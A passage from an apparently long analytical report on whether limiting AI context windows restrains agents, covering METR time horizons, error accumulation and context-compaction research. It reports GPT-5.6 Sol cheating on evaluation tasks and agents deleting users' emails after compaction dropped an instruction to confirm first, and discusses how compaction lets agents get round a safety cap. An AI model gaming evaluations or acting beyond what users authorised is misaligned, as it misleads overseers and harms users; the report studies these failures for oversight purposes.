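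A model with a million-token window can read all 50 papers in the review (600,000 tokens) once and compare any two directly. A 32K window holds only two papers at a time, with some room for reasoning. Comparing all 1,225 pairs in full would therefore mean processing about 29 million tokens, 49 times as many. Notes of 400 tokens per paper would reduce the whole review to 20,000 tokens, which fits easily, but the model would have to write them before it knew which comparisons mattered.

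## Whether a shorter window shortens the tasks an agent can finish

Agents that repair programs or enter machine learning competitions lost little performance when researchers cut their context to 16K or 32K tokens, but those tasks were short. A context cap is supposed to hold back much longer work, such as a project that would take an engineer a week. The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on long tasks.

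### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task.

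The agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 320 minutes and β = 1, chosen for illustration, an agent would complete 80% of tasks that take people 80 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them 21 hours.

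The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

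That makes the horizon a reasonable test of a context cap, since an agent on such a task needs some of its history. But METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Most real jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project, and METR compares its human testers to new hires who have neither. A cap might reduce performance more on jobs where an agent has to read that background first.

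### From minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of the results beside the models' advertised context windows. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Context window | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 32K | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
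| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128K | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 200K | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200K | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200K | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 400K | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200K | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
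| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 200K, or 1 million as an option | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values for the earlier models may differ somewhat. The January figures show the horizon doubling about every 131 days since 2023.

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, puts the number of tasks that long at five.

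Cheating has made the newest figures even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news article on the update, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are again estimates.

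The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the January-style analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are off by the typical difference between testers, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

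### Horizons and windows side by side

Windows and horizons have both grown since 2023, but at different rates. GPT-4 Turbo had four times the window of the original GPT-4 and almost exactly the same horizon. Anthropic's standard window stayed at 200K from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, while the horizon rose from one hour to more than five. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the window grew about sixfold and the horizon about ninetyfold.

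So a longer window was not enough to lengthen agents' tasks, and most of the improvement in 2025 came from something else. But the comparison can't show how short the window could have been without shortening the tasks agents could finish. If METR's tasks never needed more than 100K tokens, every model since GPT-4 Turbo would have had more context than it needed. The table would look the same, yet a 32K cap might still have cut all the later horizons sharply.

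Claude Opus 4.5 probably also used its 200K tokens more reliably than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and better long-context training may be part of why it could finish longer tasks. Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes the context length but keeps the same model.

### What extra tokens bought

METR came close to such an experiment in February 2026, while testing critics' suspicion that its simple harnesses were limiting models' performance. It compared those harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models.

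METR had tested Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, adds to-do lists and lets the main agent start other agents to search code or plan. METR had tested GPT-5 with Triframe, in which extra copies of the model propose and rate actions before each step. OpenAI's Codex is a simpler loop with a better tool for editing files.

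Neither specialised harness gave a significant gain. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%), and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

METR limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 to 16 million. Because Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it used more tokens, METR ran it again with a limit of 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

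It is tempting to compare these budgets with the window and conclude that Opus 4.5 worked through 40 windows of text. But METR doesn't specify what the budget counts. Because the harness resends the context with every call, a running total could count each token once or count it every time the model reads it. The program repair described at the start, which begins with 10,000 tokens and adds 900 with each of 200 calls, comes to 190,000 tokens on the first method. On the second, the input alone comes to

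200 × 10,000 + 900 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 199) = 19.9 million tokens.

An agent whose context grew at that rate would use up 8 million tokens after about 123 calls. Its context would then hold only 120,000 tokens, too few to fill a 200K window. With 32 million tokens, it could make about 256 calls, enough to exceed the window.

Whichever way tokens are counted, Opus 4.5 did not need more of them. If repeated input counts toward the budget, raising the budget from a little over half a context window to more than a full one made almost no difference. If each token counts only once, the agent had already replaced its context dozens of times, and doing so more often did not help. The failures METR describes are consistent with this. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In others, it used most of its limited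 queries in an automated script that never printed the answers.

The test is limited evidence about a cap because it involved one model and METR never made the window smaller. METR also acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks driving the original horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The harness may also matter more when context is limited, as it did for GPT-6.1 Sol in NVIDIA's study.

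### What stops agents on long tasks

There are several competing explanations of why agents fail at long tasks, and a cap would have a different effect under each.

If agents fail because they run out of context, limiting context length should restrain them effectively. DeepSeek's gains from training on million-token runs support that explanation. Those gains were on unusually long tasks, which may be why METR saw nothing similar.

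The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). A longer task has more steps, the agent has some chance of failing at each, and one failure can ruin the task. On this account, a cap on context length would matter only if it changed the chance of failing at a step.

Others blame a loss of focus. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs reached this view after watching agents run a simulated business in *Vending-Bench* (2025). Their agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, then turned to irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. If the clutter in a long context causes some of these failures, capping its length could make agents better at long tasks.

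The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the main obstacle is that models don't learn on the job. Human employees improve over months of feedback, whereas a model's weights stay the same from one task to the next. On that view, an agent can keep what it has learned only in its context window and its files, so capping the window would take away some of the little learning it can do. This loss would hardly show on METR's tasks, because they don't require prior experience of the project.

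METR's newer tasks suggest that models also have weak judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the best recent models came close to the required standard.

Results from real workplaces also suggest that space isn't the usual problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, collected figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the two companies. By Faisal's account of that analysis, the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Leading models accept about a million tokens, so few tasks that short can have failed for lack of room.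 Naam notes the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. An 80% horizon is also always shorter than a 50% one. Models may also have lacked background that employees had, but that depends more on what the context contained than on how much it could hold.

### How errors add up

Ord's explanation is the easiest to put into numbers. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake is fatal, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It reaches even odds of failure after

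n = ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent finish tasks about ten times longer at the same odds, with no change in the context window. This is one way task horizons could have grown so much faster than windows.

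In Ord's version, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this model fitted METR's original data well.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, that horizon would imply a success rate between 40% and 63% on each of these tasks. The chance of six successes in a row would then be at most about 6%, and the chance of six failures at most about 5%. So the risk wasn't constant, and only some of the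 tasks contained something GPT-5 couldn't do.

A similar problem appears at shorter lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. If models failed at a constant rate per minute, a 30-minute task would have been much harder than a two-minute one, because it is 15 times as long. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes.

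An agent's error rate can also rise as it works. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a simple task that needed no planning. Each model had a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn it had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the turns went on. The growing context caused part of the decline, but models also made more mistakes when their context contained earlier mistakes, including ones the researchers had planted. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

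A rising error rate changes the arithmetic a good deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of error at step k is

e(k) = e₀ · (1 + k/100),

so it has doubled by the hundredth step and tripled by the two-hundredth. With e₀ = 1%, the agent reaches even odds after about 54 steps instead of 69. With e₀ = 0.1%, it gets there after about 285 instead of 693. The better the agent, the more it loses to a deteriorating context.

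Suppose a cap forces this agent to start with a clean context every 44 steps, as a 50,000-token window would in the program repair. If each restart kept everything the agent needed, the average error rate would be 1.22 times the starting rate, and the better agent would last for about 568 steps, almost twice as many as without the cap.

A restart won't usually keep everything, though, and agents depend on their history to catch mistakes. A programming agent that breaks something can run the tests, see what failed and undo its last change. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1% and it lasts for 693 steps. If a cap hides some of the evidence and the agent repairs only 80%, the effective error rate doubles to 0.2% and it lasts for about 346 steps. The earlier checkers puzzle was an extreme case, because each call saw only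 the current position.

A cap therefore raises the error rate in some ways and lowers it in others, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. An agent with good tests to run can check its work without remembering its earlier steps, but one that is revising a long contract or tracing an intermittent fault has less to check against.

### Agents with more or less memory

Vending-Bench tested the effect of memory more directly. The agent ran a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was easy, but a full run took more than 20 million tokens. In the main experiments, the agent had only about the last 30,000 tokens of its history in context, but it could also write to a notepad and a simple database.

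That was enough for agents to work competently for long stretches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, despite a working context that many developers would now consider tiny. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between those failures and when the context filled up, and concluded that a lack of memory was not the cause. When they varied how much history the agent could see, a larger memory did not consistently help.

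The models are nearly two years old and were probably worse than current ones at using a long context, so extra history may have distracted them more than it would distract a model today. An agent running a vending machine also has little to remember precisely, since a record of stock, prices and pending orders fits on a page.

Results were similar with stronger models in Belcak and colleagues' programming tests and NVIDIA's machine learning competitions. The clearest opposite result comes from *AgentLongBench*, where every earlier clue to the puzzle remained relevant.

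### How much of the horizon a cap could remove

Running METR's tasks with one model at several window sizes would answer the question directly, but nobody appears to have done this. The existing evidence supports only a rough range.

The effect is plausibly largest when the harness stops once the context is full. In the program repair case, a 50,000-token window leaves room for 44 calls instead of 200. If the time a task takes a human rises in proportion to the calls the agent needs, and the agent had been using its whole window, its horizon would fall to 22% of what it was, for example from twelve hours to about two hours and 40 minutes.

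With a harness that summarises or deletes old text, the loss could be far smaller. Take the 2.2 points that Belcak and colleagues' agents lost at worst on programming and command-line work with a 16K limit, and suppose the same happened to an agent at its 50% horizon. Its success rate there would drop to 47.8%. With β = 1 in METR's formula, the new horizon h′ would be

h′ = h × 0.478/0.522 = 0.92h,

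a reduction of 8%. If success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the same drop costs more. With β = 0.5 the reduction is 16%.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, progress would make up for an 8% reduction in about two weeks and a reduction to 22% in about eight months. The second figure could be too low, since some of the recent progress may depend on the long windows that the cap would take away. But a developer would have to expect even a successful cap to restrain agents less as models make fewer mistakes per step.

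Even a very low cap leaves a model able to finish some short tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test in which the model had to answer puzzles and other short problems without writing any reasoning first. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Those tasks differ from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that even with no room in its window for a chain of thought, a model could still do pieces of work that take people 15 minutes or more. That same window would ruin its performance on most of the harder reasoning tests, and developers could still try to use a harness to join the pieces of work together.

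Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks that take people less than a day, so the effect of a context cap is least certain for longer tasks, which matter most to anyone worried about agents. Over weeks, an agent makes many decisions whose reasons it may need again, and it may lose some of those reasons each time it writes a summary. A cap could therefore limit an agent much more on tasks of that length than on an eight-hour task, unless the agent is good at deciding what to keep.

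## Compaction: continuing a task after the window fills

Claude Code and many other harnesses now compact automatically, which means the agent replaces its old context with a summary and has to decide what to keep. Many agents would therefore already have a way to continue working under a context cap, and how strongly the cap restrains them depends on how much information they lose when they compact.

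### How it works

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version of compaction in *CompactionRL*. A turn here means one model response and the tool result that follows it.

1. After each turn, the harness checks how much space is left. It starts a compaction when

   C − |h| < T,

   where C is the size of the window, |h| is the number of tokens already in it and T is a threshold.

2. The harness adds a request for a summary to the end of the context. The request lists what to cover, including the user's aims, the files examined or changed, errors and how the agent dealt with them, unfinished tasks and the work in progress.

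3. The model writes the summary while it can still see the whole history.

4. The harness discards the history and builds a new context:

   developer's instructions + summary + last k turns.

   Li and colleagues keep the last two turns word for word, so the agent knows exactly where it was.

5. The agent continues until it finishes or space runs low again.

Li and colleagues set the threshold at 10,240 tokens and allowed at most three compactions. The program repair described earlier has 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and 200 tool calls of 900 tokens each. If its window is 80,000 tokens and each summary takes 3,000, every new context starts with the 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, the summary, and 1,800 tokens for the last two turns.

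| Stretch of work | Tokens at the start | Tool calls | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10,000 | 1 to 67 | 70,300 |
| After the first | 14,800 | 68 to 129 | 70,600 |
| After the second | 14,800 | 130 to 191 | 70,600 |
| After the third | 14,800 | 192 to 200 | 22,900 |

Without compaction, the agent would have filled its context window after 77 calls. With three compactions it could make up to 263 calls, and a fourth would add another 62. The limit of three is a setting in the harness, so whoever runs the agent can raise it.

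By the end, the agent's only record of its first 60 or so calls is a summary of a summary of a summary. This record holds far less than the window could in theory, because when the model writes each summary, it has to predict which details later steps will need.

### From harness feature to trained skill

At first, harnesses compacted the context of models that had never been trained to work from a summary. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) studied web research agents with 32K-token windows. Many of the agents' failed attempts had needed more than that. The ReSum method passes the history to a separate summarising model, then restarts the agent with only the question and the summary. This improved results on three tests by an average of 4.5% without training the agent. Using reinforcement learning to train the agent to work from summaries added a further 8.2%.

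The summarising model stayed fixed during that training. SUPO, another method from 2025, trained a single model to do the task and write the summaries. It ran several attempts at each task, compared the results and gave every part of an attempt the same credit.

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a coding model that uses compaction. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) called it the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". The model compacts its session each time it nears the context limit, until the task is done. OpenAI said it had seen the model work on a single task for more than 24 hours, and that compaction let it finish work that would previously have failed for lack of context.

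The company also credited compaction with better results in cybersecurity and called the model the most capable it had released in that field. The announcement doesn't show how much of the improvement came from compaction, because the model differed from its predecessor in other ways.

### How CompactionRL trains summaries

In CompactionRL, from July 2026, Li and colleagues first tested how much the quality of a summary matters. They used GLM-4.7-Flash to do the work each time and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

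A summary is hard to score directly, since one that reads well may leave out the single file path the agent needs. Li and colleagues therefore based the reward only on the final result. If the repair worked, every part of the run received the reward, including the summaries.

How strongly training reinforces a token depends on its advantage, an estimate of how much better the run went than a second network, the critic, predicted at that point. Tokens written long before the end should get less credit or blame, because so much happened afterwards. But training handles each stretch between compactions separately, which puts the final reward at the end of every stretch. An early summary would therefore get credit as though the task had succeeded the moment the model finished writing it.

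To correct this, Li and colleagues multiply the advantage by a discount:

corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the stretch,

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in all later stretches and γλ is slightly below 1. With γλ = 0.9999, chosen for illustration, a summary followed by 5,000 more tokens of the model's own writing keeps 61% of its credit. One followed by 20,000 keeps 14%.

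They also weighted every token equally. If they had weighted every stretch equally instead, a run with three compactions would have affected training more than a run with one, and a short summary would have counted as much as a long stretch of work.

Li and colleagues trained two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.AI: GLM-4.7-Flash, with a 64K window, and the larger GLM-4.5-Air, with an 80K window. They tested both on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

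| Training | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None added | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

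Compaction had mixed results when models hadn't been trained to use it. It helped GLM-4.5-Air, but after ordinary reinforcement learning, the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash scored 48.2% with compaction and 52.5% when it stopped at a full window. CompactionRL gave the best result in every column.

Removing either correction lowered GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench, to 63.0% without the discount and 60.0% without equal weighting. SUPO-style training reached 61.8%.

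Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with ordinary reinforcement learning in a 160K window. That model solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks at 160K without compaction, while the CompactionRL model solved 66.4% with an 80K window. The difference is only about five tasks out of 200, but an 80K cap would still not have restrained the CompactionRL model, and a lower cap would have restrained it little. With a 32K window, it still solved 63.0%, more than it had solved at 80K before training.

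These tasks are short, however. When Li and colleagues limited the trained model to one compaction, it scored 65.3%, about a point less than with three. The experiment shows that a model can learn to handle one or two compactions with little loss, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle the dozens needed for a project lasting weeks.

### What withholding the training would gain

A developer could keep a low cap and not teach the model to compact. The table's results give a rough estimate of how much this would limit the model. Among the models tested with compaction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 3.9 points lower on SWE-bench with ordinary reinforcement learning than with CompactionRL, and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 7.8 points lower. With β = 1 in METR's formula, those gaps would shorten the time horizon by 16% and 27%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that is about four weeks of progress for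 GLM-4.5-Air and seven for GLM-4.7-Flash. These figures are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks vary in length.

Even that much would be hard to maintain. Training GLM-4.5-Air in this skill took 1,472 processor-hours, or around $4,400 at the earlier rate of $3 an hour, so anyone with the weights and some expertise could add it. Z.AI has already used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

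Someone without access to a model's weights could have another model write its summaries. In Li and colleagues' first test, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B, close to the 56.0% it later reached through training. To prevent this, every developer of a model that summarises well would have to withhold that skill.

The developer may not want to withhold it either, since chunked reasoning depends on much the same skill.

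### Lost and distorted state

Compaction looks much less reliable in a harsher test. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model compress the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then resumed from the same point, with only as many actions as the original run had left.

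With summaries from 12 leading models, the agents finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks. The best summariser, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%.

The results depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, success fell from 52.9% with early compaction to 34.6% with late compaction, because the agent had more findings to lose. In software repair, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. By the time of a late compaction, the agent had already changed the program, and those changes remained afterward.

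Chen and colleagues checked this by giving the software agent no history or summary. It solved 71.9% of the tasks when it started from the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, but only 15.6% when it started from the original files with the same few actions left. Much of an engineering agent's memory is therefore in the files, where no context cap can limit it.

The failures fell into two broad groups. When a summary left something out, the agent tended to repeat work until it ran out of actions. The agent was more likely to stop too early when a summary distorted something, for example by presenting a guess as fact, and the agent acted on it. Li and colleagues also saw this second problem. In one of their runs, a summary listed an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later test had passed. The agent kept trying to fix a fault that no longer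 existed, and failed.

CompAct-Bench probably exaggerates how much compaction hurts performance in ordinary use. The software histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when Chen and colleagues compressed them, so the summaries had to fit into a few hundred tokens. A well-designed harness would not compact so early or so severely. The limit on actions also left the agent almost no chance to recover by looking things up again, as it normally would.

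### Training a summary to preserve behaviour

The final result of a long task is weak evidence of the quality of any one summary, since the agent can make a careless mistake even after a good summary. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) added a more direct signal, based on the idea that after a good summary, the agent should act as it would have with the full history.

They measure this by having the model continue from the summary, then checking how likely the same model would have been to write each token if it had seen the full history. The difference at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

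D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of token x given the summary and q(x) is its probability given the full history. Suppose the next token decides between running the tests and editing a file. With the full history the model would run the tests 90% of the time, but with the summary it does so only half the time. Then

D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

If the summary had changed nothing, D would be 0. RECAP rewards summaries that keep the total low. It also trains the model to act later on more as it would have with the full history.

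Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with up to three compactions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus (research) | SWE-bench Verified (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 128K, no compaction | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| None added | 32K with compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Reward for the final result | 128K, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |
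| Reward for the final result | 32K with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | 32K with compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a 32K cap lowers an agent's performance. Before training, the cap lowered scores by 8.5 points in research and 4.0 in software. NVIDIA's study of context budgets also found a larger loss in research. After RECAP, the capped model scored 1.0 point below the model trained at 128K in research and 4.4 points below it in software. How the developer trains the model can evidently affect which kind of work a cap hurts more.

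To judge a summary in RECAP, the model has to read the old history and the new continuation together, which can take almost twice the working window. A model with a hard limit of 32K tokens could therefore learn through RECAP only with a working window of about 16K. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the trained model still scored at least 60% on the research tasks with a 16K window.

### Cutting text instead of rewriting it

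Another way to avoid distortion is not to summarise at all. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, use fixed rules that only delete:

- Keep the developer's instructions, the task and the most recent turns in full.
- Drop every older tool result longer than 500 characters.
- Reduce each older tool call to its name and main arguments, such as the file it opened.
- Cut each of the agent's older thoughts to 300 characters.
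- Discard whatever the previous compaction had kept.

Under the last rule, the agent never works from a summary of a summary, but nothing survives two compactions directly. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because they think a mostly accurate summary is riskier than an obvious gap. A fluent summary may lead the agent to assume it knows everything and not check. If the agent can see that it once opened a file but can't see what was in it, it can open the file again.

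They tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which solved 59.2% of the tasks with its full 256K window.

| Context limit | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32K | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| 16K | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| 8K | 43.0% | 50.0% |

At 16K, the agent did slightly better than with the full window and cost less than half as much to run. Only the 8K limit substantially hurt performance, and a developer could hardly impose that limit without also cutting off most attempts at hard reasoning problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model scored 73.9% with its full window, 71.9% at 16K and 67.6% at 8K.

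Nguyen and colleagues also ran a much longer test, in which Kimi K2.7 repeatedly improved programs for graphics processors. A single run could use more than a million tokens. Without compaction, 98% of the runs filled the 256K window before reaching the limit of 200 steps, half of them within about 99 steps. The resulting programs ran 1.3 times as fast as the standard versions. When the agent compacted at 128K, they ran 2.2 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.6 times after 400. A full window therefore stops an agent on long tasks only if the harness doesn't compact the context.

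Ordinary summaries did nearly as well on that test, reaching 3.5 times the standard speed. The type of task probably helped both methods, because the agent could always measure its latest program again. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test CliffCompaction on document research, where an agent that forgot everything from two compactions ago might lose most of its evidence.

CliffCompaction is the most awkward result for a developer thinking of withholding compaction training, because it involves no training and no second model. Nguyen and colleagues released it as a program that sits between an agent and the model, and it worked with Claude Code even though they couldn't change Claude Code's software.

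### Models that edit their own context

In all these methods, the harness decides when to compact. Some newer agents decide for themselves, as the models in NVIDIA's study did.

*CTXAgent* (2026) gives the model two tools. One replaces a finished piece of work with a summary, and the other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The harness reminds the model to review its context every 25 rounds of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens, and compacts automatically only as a last resort. *Editing as Language* (2026) trains a model to write edits to its context as part of its ordinary output.

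*Context Language Models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Washington, Meta and elsewhere, treats the whole context as a file that the model can freely rewrite. Existing models could do this without extra training. They were 11.4% more accurate than the best earlier methods on BrowseComp-Plus while using about a fifth less computation. On a set of 12-hour tasks, they scored 5% higher with 59% less computation.

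If models keep getting better at this, the size of the window will matter less. An agent that removes each tool result right after using it might rarely reach the limit.

### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can also delete the user's restrictions on what the agent may do. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), a Fortune column, describes how Yue told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

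According to Yue's explanation, which appears on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". An instruction to be proactive may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had tried beforehand to remove all such instructions, but didn't know whether one had remained.

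In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with GPT-OSS-120B. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it did afterwards in 30 of them.

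The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions in long conversations, agent sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. In real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6% of the restrictions people had written into their requests.

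Summaries are prone to this because their purpose is to let the work continue. Li and colleagues' request for a summary calls for all the user's messages, but the note that introduces the finished summary includes an instruction to continue "without asking any further questions", which is a bad instruction for an agent that is supposed to ask before acting. The work is also easier to recover than the limits on it, since an instruction to leave the customer database alone, for example, may have existed only in the conversation.

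*The Missing Boundary* (2026) suggests that the harm comes from losing the user's restrictions, not from compaction itself. Agents never overstepped their authority when they had the full context or a summary that kept the restrictions, but they did in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them.

Wang and colleagues used a fairly simple remedy. A small model read each message from the user, copied any lasting instruction into a separate list and attached the list to every new summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions, and in tests the main model then followed them at least 93% of the time. *Governance Decay* (2026) recommends a similar method, called constraint pinning. It also cites research showing that models obey prohibitions less reliably in long conversations even without compaction, so a long window doesn't guarantee compliance either.

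A context cap affects this problem in two ways. Summaries of shorter histories keep more instructions, which favours a small window, but a small window also needs more of them. In the agent sessions that Wang and colleagues tested, the best open-weight summariser kept about 36% of instructions when it compacted 100,000 tokens and about 90% when it compacted 10,000. If each compaction has an independent 90% chance of keeping an instruction, the chance that it survives ten in a row is

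0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

Ten small compactions would then be no safer than one large one. The smaller window could be worse on a longer task, because an agent with a million-token window might finish without compacting.

A cap introduced for safety could therefore leave agents able to continue long tasks but more likely to forget what their users had forbidden. A developer who sets a cap should at least make sure that users' restrictions survive every compaction. The developer can do this in its own harness, but customers who build their own agents would have to do it themselves.

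## Files, retrieval and subagents as memory outside the window

An agent that relies only on summaries can't carry forward more than one window holds. If it can write files, it can keep as much as the disk holds and read back only what it needs next. It can also pass parts of the job to other copies of the model, each with its own window. A context cap limits how much each copy can read at once, but not how much the copies can store in total.

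### One coding task in three windows

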